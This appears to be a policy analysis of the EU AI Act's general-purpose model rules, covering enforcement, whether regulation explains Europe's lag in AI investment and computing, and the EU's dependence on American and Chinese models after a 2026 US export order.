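Besides fines, corrective orders and binding commitments are signs of progress. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later after adding privacy information and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted by Help Net Security, expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the AI Act's first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a fine would. If the AI Office has neither requested a corrective measure nor announced binding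 commitments by the end of 2027, that will be a worse sign than the absence of a fine.

### What a first decision would show

The easiest case would be against a company that has no summary of its training data and ignores the Commission's letters, because the Commission would need little technical evidence. A fine would show that companies can't ignore the Act, but it would show almost nothing about whether the AI Office can assess a dangerous model. A fine for misleading answers would be better evidence that the Office can check companies' claims, because the Office would have to discover that the answers were wrong.

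A case about the summer's incidents would be a harder test because the Commission would have to explain which duty applied, what the provider should have foreseen and which precautions would have been enough. Other companies could then compare their practices with the decision. If the case ended in binding commitments instead, the provider might improve its safety measures much sooner, but the Commission would leave the wider legal questions unanswered.

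The evidence the Commission uses in its decision will matter more than the size of the fine. If it relies on tests by its own experts, other providers will know that it can check their results too. If it relies only on the company's documents, the Office will have shown that it can find faults in a report, but not that it can tell when a convincing report is wrong.

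## Whether the rules hold back European AI

European companies train few of the leading AI models and own little of the computing power behind them. Critics of the AI Act blame regulation for much of this gap. But AI companies in Europe must also follow the GDPR, competition law and the rules for building data centres. Because these laws took effect at different times, it is possible to judge roughly how much of the gap each one explains.

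### Europe's position in figures

| Measure | Europe | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 2 (one French, one British) | United States 50, China 30, South Korea 5 |
| Share of world AI computing capacity | Under 5 percent | United States about 75 percent, China 15 percent (May 2025) |
| Share of world data centre capacity of every kind, 2025 | 20 percent (EU only) | United States 42 percent |
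| Private investment in AI, 2025 | 5 to 6 percent of the world total | United States $285.9 billion, China $12.4 billion |

The model counts come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand. The industrial AI blueprint has higher counts for the United States and China, possibly because Epoch AI keeps adding models to its list, but its count for Europe is also two. The European shares of investment and AI computing come from the blueprint, as reported in Key4biz's *AI industriale, presentato il piano di Snabe per l’Europa*. Epoch AI estimated the American and Chinese shares of computing, and The Next Web (2026) reported the investment totals.

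The EU looks much stronger in data centres than in AI computing because the data centre figure, from the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), includes buildings that host email and office software. Europe's share of AI computing may even be falling. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at roughly 5 percent, down from an estimated 6 to 7 percent in early 2025. By the end of 2026, two American sites will together have more AI capacity than all of Europe, according to Adevărul's *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China*.

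European businesses are doing better at using AI. The share of EU firms with at least ten employees that use it rose from 8.1 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2025, according to Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). The share had barely changed in the previous two years, from 7.7 percent in 2021, according to data.europa.eu. Adoption grew quickly while the EU was passing the AI Act and starting to apply it. ChatGPT and its rivals are the obvious reason for the growth, but the Act clearly did not stop it.

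Adoption also varies widely within the EU. It is 42 percent in Denmark, 37.8 percent in Finland and 16.4 percent in Italy, although firms in all three are subject to the same AI Act and GDPR.

### What timing and the British comparison suggest

The AI Act is too recent to have caused the gap. According to the Commission's assessment, European providers' share of Europe's cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has been stable since. The Commission did not propose the Act until April 2021, near the end of that decline, and the duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, so the timing does not rule it out as a cause.

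The United Kingdom is a useful comparison because it is outside the AI Act but kept its own version of the GDPR. It produced one notable model in 2025, the same number as France. However, the EU attracts barely as much venture capital for AI as the United Kingdom (Szczepanski, 2026, *Europe falls behind in the global race for AI venture capital*), despite having more than six times as many people.

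Supporters of lighter rules can reasonably cite that difference, but it is at least as good an argument for deeper capital markets. Britain had Europe's largest venture capital market long before the Commission proposed the Act, and London is home to Google DeepMind.

Surveys give the critics better evidence. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the AI Council at BCCI, reports that among EU firms that had considered using AI but did not, 70 percent gave a lack of expertise as a reason and 54 percent gave uncertainty about the legal consequences. Only 18 percent said AI was not useful. But the firms that were uncertain about legal consequences could have had several laws in mind, including the GDPR, which affects whether staff may paste customers' letters into a chatbot. Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act place no duties on a firm that only uses someone else's model.

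### The cost of complying with the general-purpose rules

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act did not estimate the cost of the duties for general-purpose AI, because lawmakers added them later. No widely accepted estimate appears to exist. The figures that business associations usually cite are for the Act's separate rules on high-risk systems.

The same is true of the best-known estimate for the whole economy. In 2021 Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, calculated that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. He relied partly on a study that CEPS and others had done for the Commission. Some of that study's researchers replied that he had misused it. Their figure of 17 percent in extra costs applied only to companies that weren't already doing any of the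 required work, and only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be a small minority.

An example shows why company size matters more than any average. Suppose, as an assumption rather than an estimate, that complying with Article 55 costs a developer €5 million a year, with €3 million going to 20 specialists at €150,000 each and €2 million to outside evaluators and computing.

| Developer's yearly spending | Cost of compliance as a share |
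|---|---|
| €50 million | 10 percent |
| €500 million | 1 percent |
| €5 billion | 0.1 percent |

A cost of 10 percent could change a start-up's plans, but a company that can train a systemic-risk model usually has a lot of money, and many would do some of this testing anyway. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, about five weeks after the duties began. The chip-equipment maker ASML led the investment, although both companies had signed the letter asking for a two-year pause. Investors were therefore willing to back a European developer after the duties took effect, though one funding round is not enough evidence to conclude that the duties are harmless.

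### What economists found after the GDPR

The GDPR is the closest precedent that economists have studied in detail. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jia, Jin and Wagman, compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Relative to the American trend, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6 percent. The data ended in September 2018, so these declines may reflect investors waiting to see how authorities would apply the law.

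The effect on apps seems to have been even larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps halved in the quarters after the GDPR took effect. The economists estimated that the lost innovation would eventually cut the apps' value to consumers by about a third. They could not compare separate European and American stores, so other causes, such as changes in Google's own policies, are harder to rule out.

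*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, has better data on how firms behaved. It uses records from a large cloud provider to compare EU firms with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less computing, relative to the American ones. The paper estimates that the law had the same effect as making data 20 percent more expensive.

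The GDPR seems to have hurt small firms most. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies around the world by how much their industries sold to the EU, and found that exposure to the GDPR reduced profits by about 8 percent and sales by about 2 percent. The fall in profits was almost twice as large for small technology companies, while the largest ones were hardly affected.

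Some of the GDPR's effects faded quickly. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors a week after the law began to apply. The market for these suppliers also became 17 percent more concentrated, because Google lost less business than its smaller rivals. By the end of 2018, websites were using as many suppliers as before.

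These studies measure costs and leave out most of the benefits, such as the value people place on their privacy. Firms that store 26 percent less data may be doing what lawmakers intended. Still, the studies together are strong evidence that a broad digital law can reduce investment and favour large companies.

That lesson applies only partly to the AI Act. The GDPR covers almost every organisation that handles personal data, while Articles 53 and 55 cover only the makers of general-purpose models, so they are unlikely to make many apps disappear. The GDPR also restricts the use of personal data, which most of the businesses it covers depend on, whereas the general-purpose duties mostly require documents and tests. The main exception is the copyright policy, which leaves developers with less training data because they must respect rightsholders' opt-outs.

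The finding on venture capital is more relevant, because investors may avoid a young European developer if they cannot tell what the AI Office will demand. Fixed compliance costs also favour Google over Mistral, just as the GDPR favoured Google over smaller advertising firms. The GDPR affects AI directly too, since developers need a legal basis for using personal data in training sets. It is probably a better starting point than the AI Act for assessing how much EU law has slowed AI so far.

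### Products that came late to Europe

Companies often cite delayed launches as proof that European rules are too strict. The table sorts well-known cases by the law that the company or a regulator mainly linked to the delay.

| Product | First launch | Launch in the EU | Main law involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | GDPR |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | GDPR |
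| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Not licensed to EU companies at launch | GDPR; Meta blamed unpredictable regulation in general |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | OpenAI named no single law |
| Live translation with Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | Digital Markets Act |

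The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, requires Apple to let rival products work with the iPhone. Apple said this could endanger users' security and that it needed more time. Part of the delay to Apple Intelligence in the EU had another cause, since Apple did not support French, German, Italian or Spanish anywhere until about the time of the EU launch.

All but one of these products first appeared before any duty on general-purpose models applied, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act for the exception. Companies prepare for laws in advance, so the AI Act could have played some part in the earlier cases. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States on the same day, 7 August 2025, less than a week after the duties began.

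A company's explanation for a delay is also weak evidence, because blaming a law puts pressure on lawmakers to change it. And some delays improve the product. The Irish data protection authority held up Bard until Google had given users more information and more control over their data.

### Capital, power and customers

Most independent analysts attribute Europe's lag in AI more to a lack of money and infrastructure than to the AI Act. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, a study for the research organisation RAND, call a lack of European capital the chief cause of the lag in frontier AI. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU’s AI Power Play*, blames underfunding, divided markets and reliance on foreign infrastructure, and warns that deregulation would fix none of these. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* accepts that regulation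 explains some of the lag in adoption, but "not as much as the lobbyists would like".

Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Commission's assessment, while the French cloud company OVHcloud invested €361 million in its entire 2025 financial year.

Electricity prices are another handicap. Industrial users pay an average of €0.19 per kilowatt-hour in the EU, compared with €0.09 in the United States and €0.08 in China. The Commission says energy makes up 40 to 50 percent of a data centre's operating costs. If the share is 45 percent at the average EU price, paying the American price would cut operating costs by about 24 percent. But prices differ widely within the EU. Industrial users pay €0.10 in Finland and almost €0.30 in Ireland.

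For AI, the wait for a grid connection may matter more than the price of electricity. AI data centres spend so much on chips that electricity is a smaller part of their total cost, but the chips are useless without power. A connection takes three to five years in Italy or Spain and seven to ten in established hubs such as Frankfurt and Dublin. A de facto moratorium on new data centres in Dublin has reportedly held up €8 billion to €10 billion of investment. Mistral has warned that a lack of data centre capacity could make it harder to develop AI models in Europe.

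European companies also struggle to find customers outside their home countries. OVHcloud earns 48 percent of its revenue in France, and its competitor IONOS earned 56 percent of its revenue in Germany in 2024. American cloud companies grew in a single large market with help from big government contracts, including a $600 million contract the CIA gave Amazon in 2013. The think tank interface argues that the Commission focuses too much on building computing capacity and not enough on who will pay to use it.

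Some of these obstacles are also regulations. Data centre developers face different building permits, environmental reviews and energy rules in each country, and planning delays have led companies to cancel or postpone projects in Ireland and Luxembourg. So the critics are right that rules hold back European AI, but planning and grid rules probably hold it back more than the duties on general-purpose models do.

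The Commission's evidence for this should be read with some caution. The Commission wrote its assessment to justify a law on data centres, so it looked for obstacles to building them and did not test the effect of the AI Act. It also has little incentive to blame a law that it proposed and now enforces.

### What policymakers plan to fix

In April 2026 the AI Office asked an expert forum how Europe could become stronger in frontier AI. In July the office published findings from more than 100 experts, including people from AI developers, investors, universities and national governments. According to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), the experts' most urgent priorities for the next two years were computing infrastructure and the energy to run it. They also wanted more capital for growing companies, more legal certainty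 about training data, and better ways to attract and keep skilled people.

The legal problem on that list concerns copyright and data protection. The summary does not mention the safety duties in Article 55 as an obstacle, and it includes "regulatory strength" among the assets that give Europe bargaining power. The AI Office both wrote the summary and enforces those duties, so the summary may understate how strongly some experts objected to them. But the European developers and investors in the forum had good reason to raise the subject if it was their main concern.

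The industrial AI blueprint of 30 November makes a similar diagnosis. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy, wants to raise Europe's share of world AI computing to 15 percent by 2030. He says Europe has 12 to 18 months to speed up, according to Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*. He would rather fund specialised models for industry than compete at any price with the most expensive American and Chinese models. He also calls for simpler regulation, including common rules for self-driving vehicles in all 27 EU countries, according to Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale*.

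The computing goal is extremely ambitious. If world capacity grows tenfold by 2030, Europe's would have to grow about thirtyfold to triple its share. Europe 2031 projects that the share will reach 8 percent in 2028 and fall back to slightly above 5 percent by 2031.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission published in June 2026, is the main legislative response. It aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. The Commission chose faster permits and financial support over only encouraging governments to cooperate, as its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) explains. Parliament's research service found gaps in the Commission's analysis of the effect on electricity grids, according to Mondaq. These gaps are a serious weakness, because faster building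 permits help little if data centres still wait seven years for a grid connection.

The EU also plans AI gigafactories, very large computing sites that public and private investors would finance together. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) foresaw up to five, each with more than 100,000 advanced processors. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Five sites with 100,000 of these chips each would increase that capacity by about 3 percent. Newer processors would add more, but world capacity has also been more than tripling each year. The call for proposals closed on 12 November 2026, with a target of €30 billion in investment, according to Industrial Info.

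### What sixteen months of evidence can show

The duties on general-purpose models have applied for sixteen months, but the Commission has been able to enforce them for only four, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. Any study done now could therefore measure only part of the rules' effect.

Economists will also find the AI Act harder to study than the GDPR. Jia, Jin and Wagman could use American start-ups as a comparison group because many had few European customers. The leading American model developers all sell in Europe and have the same duties there as Mistral, so comparing them with European developers would not isolate the effect of the law. The investment boom since 2023 could also hide a moderate loss caused by the law.

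The AI Office could gather better evidence by asking providers what they spend on each duty and publishing the totals without naming companies. Researchers could also compare release dates in the EU and elsewhere for models launched since August 2025, and check whether European developers keep their models just below the compute threshold. If they do, Europe probably has fewer capable models because of the threshold.

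It is fairly clear from the evidence so far that the general-purpose duties did not create Europe's gap in models, investment or computing, and that removing them would leave the gap's largest causes in place. Whether the duties will widen the gap is still uncertain. The risk is greatest for a European developer that is just large enough to fall under Article 55 but still has to persuade investors that it can keep up.

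## Whether the EU can act without the United States and China

American companies make almost every frontier model sold in Europe, and Chinese companies make the best open ones. The EU can regulate these companies because they want European customers, but it cannot make them sell their best models in Europe, and their governments can stop them from selling there. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to two of the most capable models for eighteen days.

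### How far the European market carries EU rules

The AI Act covers a market of about 450 million people and applies to foreign companies that sell there, as Mondaq's *AI Act Beyond The EU* explains. In the past, foreign companies often followed EU rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Csernatoni, like others, calls this outsize influence the "Brussels effect".

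The Act's rules on testing and security should have a strong effect outside Europe, because a developer trains and protects one model for all its customers. But the developer can easily choose which countries may use the finished model, so a rule that companies consider too costly may lead them to withhold the model from Europe instead of complying.

The list of companies that signed the Code of Practice moderately supports the argument. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. Meta refused, but it still offers its AI assistant in the EU, so it has to meet the Act's duties in another way. But several signatories had written similar safety policies before the Code existed. Their signatures show that the EU can turn a voluntary practice into a commitment it can check, but not that it changed what the companies did.

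The American state laws are weaker evidence of EU influence. California and New York passed their laws on frontier developers within six months of the final Code, and both require safety frameworks and incident reports. But California's legislature passed a stricter bill in August 2024, before work on the Code began, and the governor vetoed it. Both states also use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order, rather than the EU's 10^25. American lawmakers and the drafters of the Code probably borrowed from the companies' own policies.

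The state laws also help the EU because a company that must report incidents to California and New York gains less from avoiding similar duties in Europe.

### What a company loses by staying away

A provider can respond to strict rules by withholding a model from the EU, as Meta did with some of its Llama models. Chinese developers have done this too, including Tencent, whose licence for its open Hunyuan models excludes the EU.

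Leaving the EU market would be expensive for most large companies. The maximum fine for a large provider is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, so a developer that earns a tenth of its revenue in the EU would lose more in a year by leaving than by paying the maximum fine once. A developer's threat to withdraw is more credible when it is short of chips, because it can sell the same computing capacity to customers elsewhere. The threat is also credible for models that the developer offers to only a few customers.

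Mythos was such a model. While the Commission was still in talks with Anthropic about it in May 2026, OpenAI volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The powers the Commission has had since August would help it inspect a model on the EU market, but they do not give a European bank or hospital the right to buy one. A company that never offers a model in Europe may have no duties for that model.

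### Eighteen days without the best models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using them. Anthropic could not separate these people from other users on a shared cloud service, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order was by several accounts the first export control aimed at specific AI models, according to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*. Officials were apparently worried about a method for getting past Fable's safeguards, while Anthropic said other companies' models had much the same abilities.

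The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot later warned in a speech that total dependence on others exposed Europe to a "kill switch". The National's report on the speech, *'Don't be a spectator'* (2026), says that 70 to 80 percent of Europeans use American models, although this is probably a share of AI users rather than of the whole population.

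EU law had nothing to do with the June order, so lighter European rules would not have prevented it. The order also shows that the Trump administration accepts some control of AI. Earlier that month, the administration had issued an executive order on testing the most advanced models before release.

The Commission responded on 7 July with an action plan on AI and cybersecurity. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* reports that the Commission and ENISA will draft criteria by the end of 2026 for giving European authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and researchers access to advanced models. The document will include emergency measures in case a company or foreign government withdraws a model. The Commission will also explore buying access jointly. The plan has no legal force, so its value depends on what the companies and the US government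 agree to.

### The Transformative AI Strategy for Europe

A group of economists, former officials and computer scientists proposed a much larger response on 14 September. The group includes Margrethe Vestager, who ran EU competition policy for a decade, and the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion. Their paper, *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial. Europe could make an arrangement with foreign developers or build its own frontier model, and the paper concentrates on the first option because the second would cost so much. Other writers have discussed a cheaper option, in which businesses run open models on their own computers.

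| Option | What Europe would do | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to foreign models | Build data centres and use its position in the supply chain to negotiate | €100 billion committed by Europe, plus €1.5 trillion from private investors | The US government can overrule the companies |
| A European frontier model | Pay for computing power, researchers and repeated training runs | Hundreds of billions of euros, according to the Commission's July plan | It would take years and could fail |
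| Open models | Download models and adapt them | Mainly the cost of running them | The best come from China, which may stop sharing them |

The amounts in the first row, from Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026), would pay for tripling Europe's share of world AI computing by 2030. Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic experts, gave a slightly lower total of €1.3 trillion for 45 gigawatts of extra capacity, according to Krone's *Experten-Papier*. That is about €29 billion per gigawatt. The €100 billion alone is ten times the public money behind the EU's current call for AI gigafactories.

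The strategy's supporters hope these data centres would give Europe something to bargain with. In *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot*, Judith Dada similarly proposes making Europe the best place for American companies to build, in return for firm access agreements. She also wants a coalition with countries such as Japan, South Korea, Canada and Britain, because each controls part of the supply chain or has skills the others need.

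But a contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, since the company had to obey its own government. A guarantee would need an agreement with Washington and a way to deter Washington from breaking it. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, reports that the strategy calls for willing member states to use chokepoints such as ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. ASML does give Europe leverage, but it is difficult to use because the Dutch government, not the Commission, licenses the exports, and the machines contain American parts. Stopping sales would also reduce the supply of chips that Europe needs.

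Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) examined Europe's position in a December report for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations. According to the Centre's summary, European models are six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones. The summary concludes that market size and ASML give Europe leverage in theory, but that geopolitical sensitivities and partners' fears about spreading powerful systems limit it in practice.

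Critics object to the bargain itself. The economist Cristina Caffarra argues in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that tying European industry to American labs is "a recipe for further capture". Frederike, in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, criticises a similar plan for ignoring the consequences if its assumptions proved wrong, including the loss of billions of euros and more European dependence on three American cloud companies. In one of the four possible markets Gahntz (2026) describes in *Who Wins AI?*, training becomes so cheap that models stop being a chokepoint. Europe would then have paid heavily for access to models it could buy anywhere.

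However, the AI Office's expert forum found that models behind the frontier were "an imperfect substitute" for the best ones, according to the European Commission, so waiting for prices to fall is also risky. *Cómo Europa puede ahorrar un billón de euros y ganar la carrera*, by Hazan, Benbara and Lefort, offers a sensible way to limit both risks. Europe can buy chips within about eighteen months of raising the money, but needs five to ten years to develop clean power, data centres and training expertise. It should therefore start with these and delay the largest spending on chips until the market is clearer.

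If the EU is asking Washington for guaranteed access, it will hesitate to order an American model off the market. But Agenda Digitale's *Intelligenza artificiale, la via per la sovranità secondo l'AI Office* reports that the expert forum's idea of sovereignty included using independent audits to control how foreign systems operate in Europe. The strategy also calls for Europe to lead the world in testing and security technology. Most outside evaluators are now based elsewhere, so a serious enforcement programme could help create that industry in Europe.

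### American pressure on EU digital law

Trump's threats have mostly concerned EU laws on platforms and competition, but European AI companies are among the possible targets.

| Date | American action |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Trump orders officials to consider tariffs against foreign digital taxes and rules |
| August 2025 | Trump threatens tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries whose digital rules harm American companies |
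| December 2025 | After the EU fines X, the US trade representative threatens fees and restrictions on European service companies, naming Mistral among others; the State Department bars former commissioner Thierry Breton from the country |
| July 2026 | After the Commission announces the €890 million fine on Google, Trump says the EU will pay "a very big price", according to Soares |

The threats have not stopped the Commission. In September 2025 it reportedly delayed another fine on Google for several days because of trade concerns, but then imposed it, at €2.95 billion. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), Google changed how it displays search results in September 2026, about two months after the latest fine, and no longer favors its own services. An American company can thus change its product even while the US president is attacking the law.

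The EU may find it harder to resist US pressure over AI than over trade. US tariffs hurt European exporters, but the EU can respond with tariffs of its own. If Washington withheld an AI model that European companies use every day, the damage would be immediate, and Europe has no equivalent model to withhold in return. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under the AI Act, so nobody knows how it would respond to such a threat.

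The EU and the United States also disagree about international AI rules. In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which more than 60 countries, including China, signed, according to ECFR's *Regulate or stagnate* (2025). By late September 2026 Trump had called concern about AI's existential risks a "hoax" and rejected global regulation, the Armenian site Mitk.am reported. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said on 29 September that the EU would keep seeking international agreements on AI safety despite American opposition.

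### What changed in autumn 2026

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. The EU then renewed its push for a global pact, hoping that a weaker Trump would be easier to persuade, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees an opening for talks with Congress on the subject, but does not expect quick results.

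The election changed less than this suggests. Bertoldi and Buti (2026) point out in *How the Midterms Could Deflate the AI Bubble* that most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, which the Democrats do not have, and that Trump has threatened to veto AI regulation. ECFR's *Friendlier Congress, restless president* adds that Trump keeps wide powers over tariffs and may look for victories abroad after losing at home. New Democratic governors could have an effect sooner. Bertoldi and Buti expect those in Texas, Ohio, Iowa and Georgia to tighten rules on data centres. That could make European sites more attractive to American developers, if Europe can connect them to the grid.

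On 16 October, Politico published a confidential federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws, although Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. The override may matter most for the EU. If Congress replaced the state laws with weaker rules, European duties would again look unusually strict to American companies, which would gain more by avoiding them.

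In late September, Finland and Norway led an initiative for an international safety body to monitor AI. Another 20 countries signed it, and the EU offered its support. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board, which the November open letter to EU leaders endorsed. Its name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis. That board coordinates standards for banks but cannot impose them, so governments write them into their own laws. A similar board for AI could agree on common tests and incident reports, and the EU could adopt them through the Code without waiting for a treaty.

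Such a body could start without the United States and China, but it would have little information about the models that matter most. Virkkunen is also working through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The United States chairs the G20 in 2026 and the G7 in 2027, so it can keep the subject off at least one of their agendas until 2028.

After a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. If the two governments agree on how to handle dangerous models, they could make the world much safer without consulting Europe. But they could also settle on minimum standards weaker than the Code, which would give American companies a new argument against anything stricter.

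### Chinese companies and models anyone can download

On 9 October, Virkkunen confirmed in Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) that the Commission had sent binding information requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, which she did not name. The Chinese companies' answers will test whether the Commission can enforce the AI Act against developers with few staff or assets in Europe.

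An earlier privacy case is discouraging because a European regulator had to rely on two American companies to enforce its decision against a Chinese developer. In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to meet the EU's rules on transferring personal data or withdraw its app. When DeepSeek did neither, Kamp asked Apple and Google to act against the app in their German stores, according to Mediafax's *O aplicație de inteligență artificială riscă să fie eliminată*.

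The Commission cannot use app stores to restrict a model that people download directly. For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI has published Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, for free. If Moonshot ignored the Commission, officials would have to decide whether to pursue the European businesses that host the model.

A developer can also write a licence that excludes Europe, as Tencent has done. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly rules out the EU market and another company builds the model into a product for sale there, that company becomes the model's provider. This closes a loophole, but the duties fall on a business that did not train the model. That business could test the model for dangerous abilities, but it could hardly summarise training data it has never seen.

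If American companies answer the Commission's requests and Chinese companies do not, Trump will have a better argument that EU law is unfair because it mainly burdens Americans. The Commission can weaken that argument by fining a Chinese company that ignores a request, even if it struggles to collect the money.

China may soon restrict foreign access to its most advanced AI models, including open ones. Kilo's *Europe Needs An AI Strategy* cites a 7 July Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had discussed doing so. Such restrictions would mean fewer new models in Europe that the EU cannot recall. Europe would also lose its cheapest alternative to American models, and therefore some bargaining power.

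### Which foreign events would change EU rules

The EU can require tests, documents and incident reports on its own, because a company can meet these duties without giving up its lead. It would need more help from other countries to make companies slow or stop development, because they would do most of the affected work outside Europe, and a company that complied would fall behind any rival that did not. Such a duty is therefore much more likely after an agreement that includes the United States and preferably China.

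| Foreign development | Tighter EU rules become | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passes federal duties similar to the Code | More likely | Stricter rules would put Europe at less of a disadvantage |
| Congress overrides state laws and adds little | Less likely | The EU would be more isolated |
| Washington and Beijing agree on tests or limits and invite others to join | More likely | The EU would need rules to carry out the agreement |
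| An American or Chinese model causes serious damage in several countries | More likely | Governments would find it harder to defend waiting |
| Trump links new tariffs to the AI Act | Less likely | Exporting countries would want to avoid a trade war |
| Washington cuts off a leading model again | Less likely at first | Governments would put restoring access first |

If another cut-off persuaded Europeans to spend heavily on their own computing power and models, the EU would depend less on American goodwill after a few years and could enforce its rules with more confidence. But new European developers would then lobby for lighter duties, as Mistral and Aleph Alpha did in 2023.

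The new Congress meets in January 2027, and a federal AI bill would probably need many months to pass, if it passes at all. The Commission has until about the end of 2027 to propose changes that could become law before the European elections. It will probably have to decide what to propose without knowing whether the United States will have a federal AI law.
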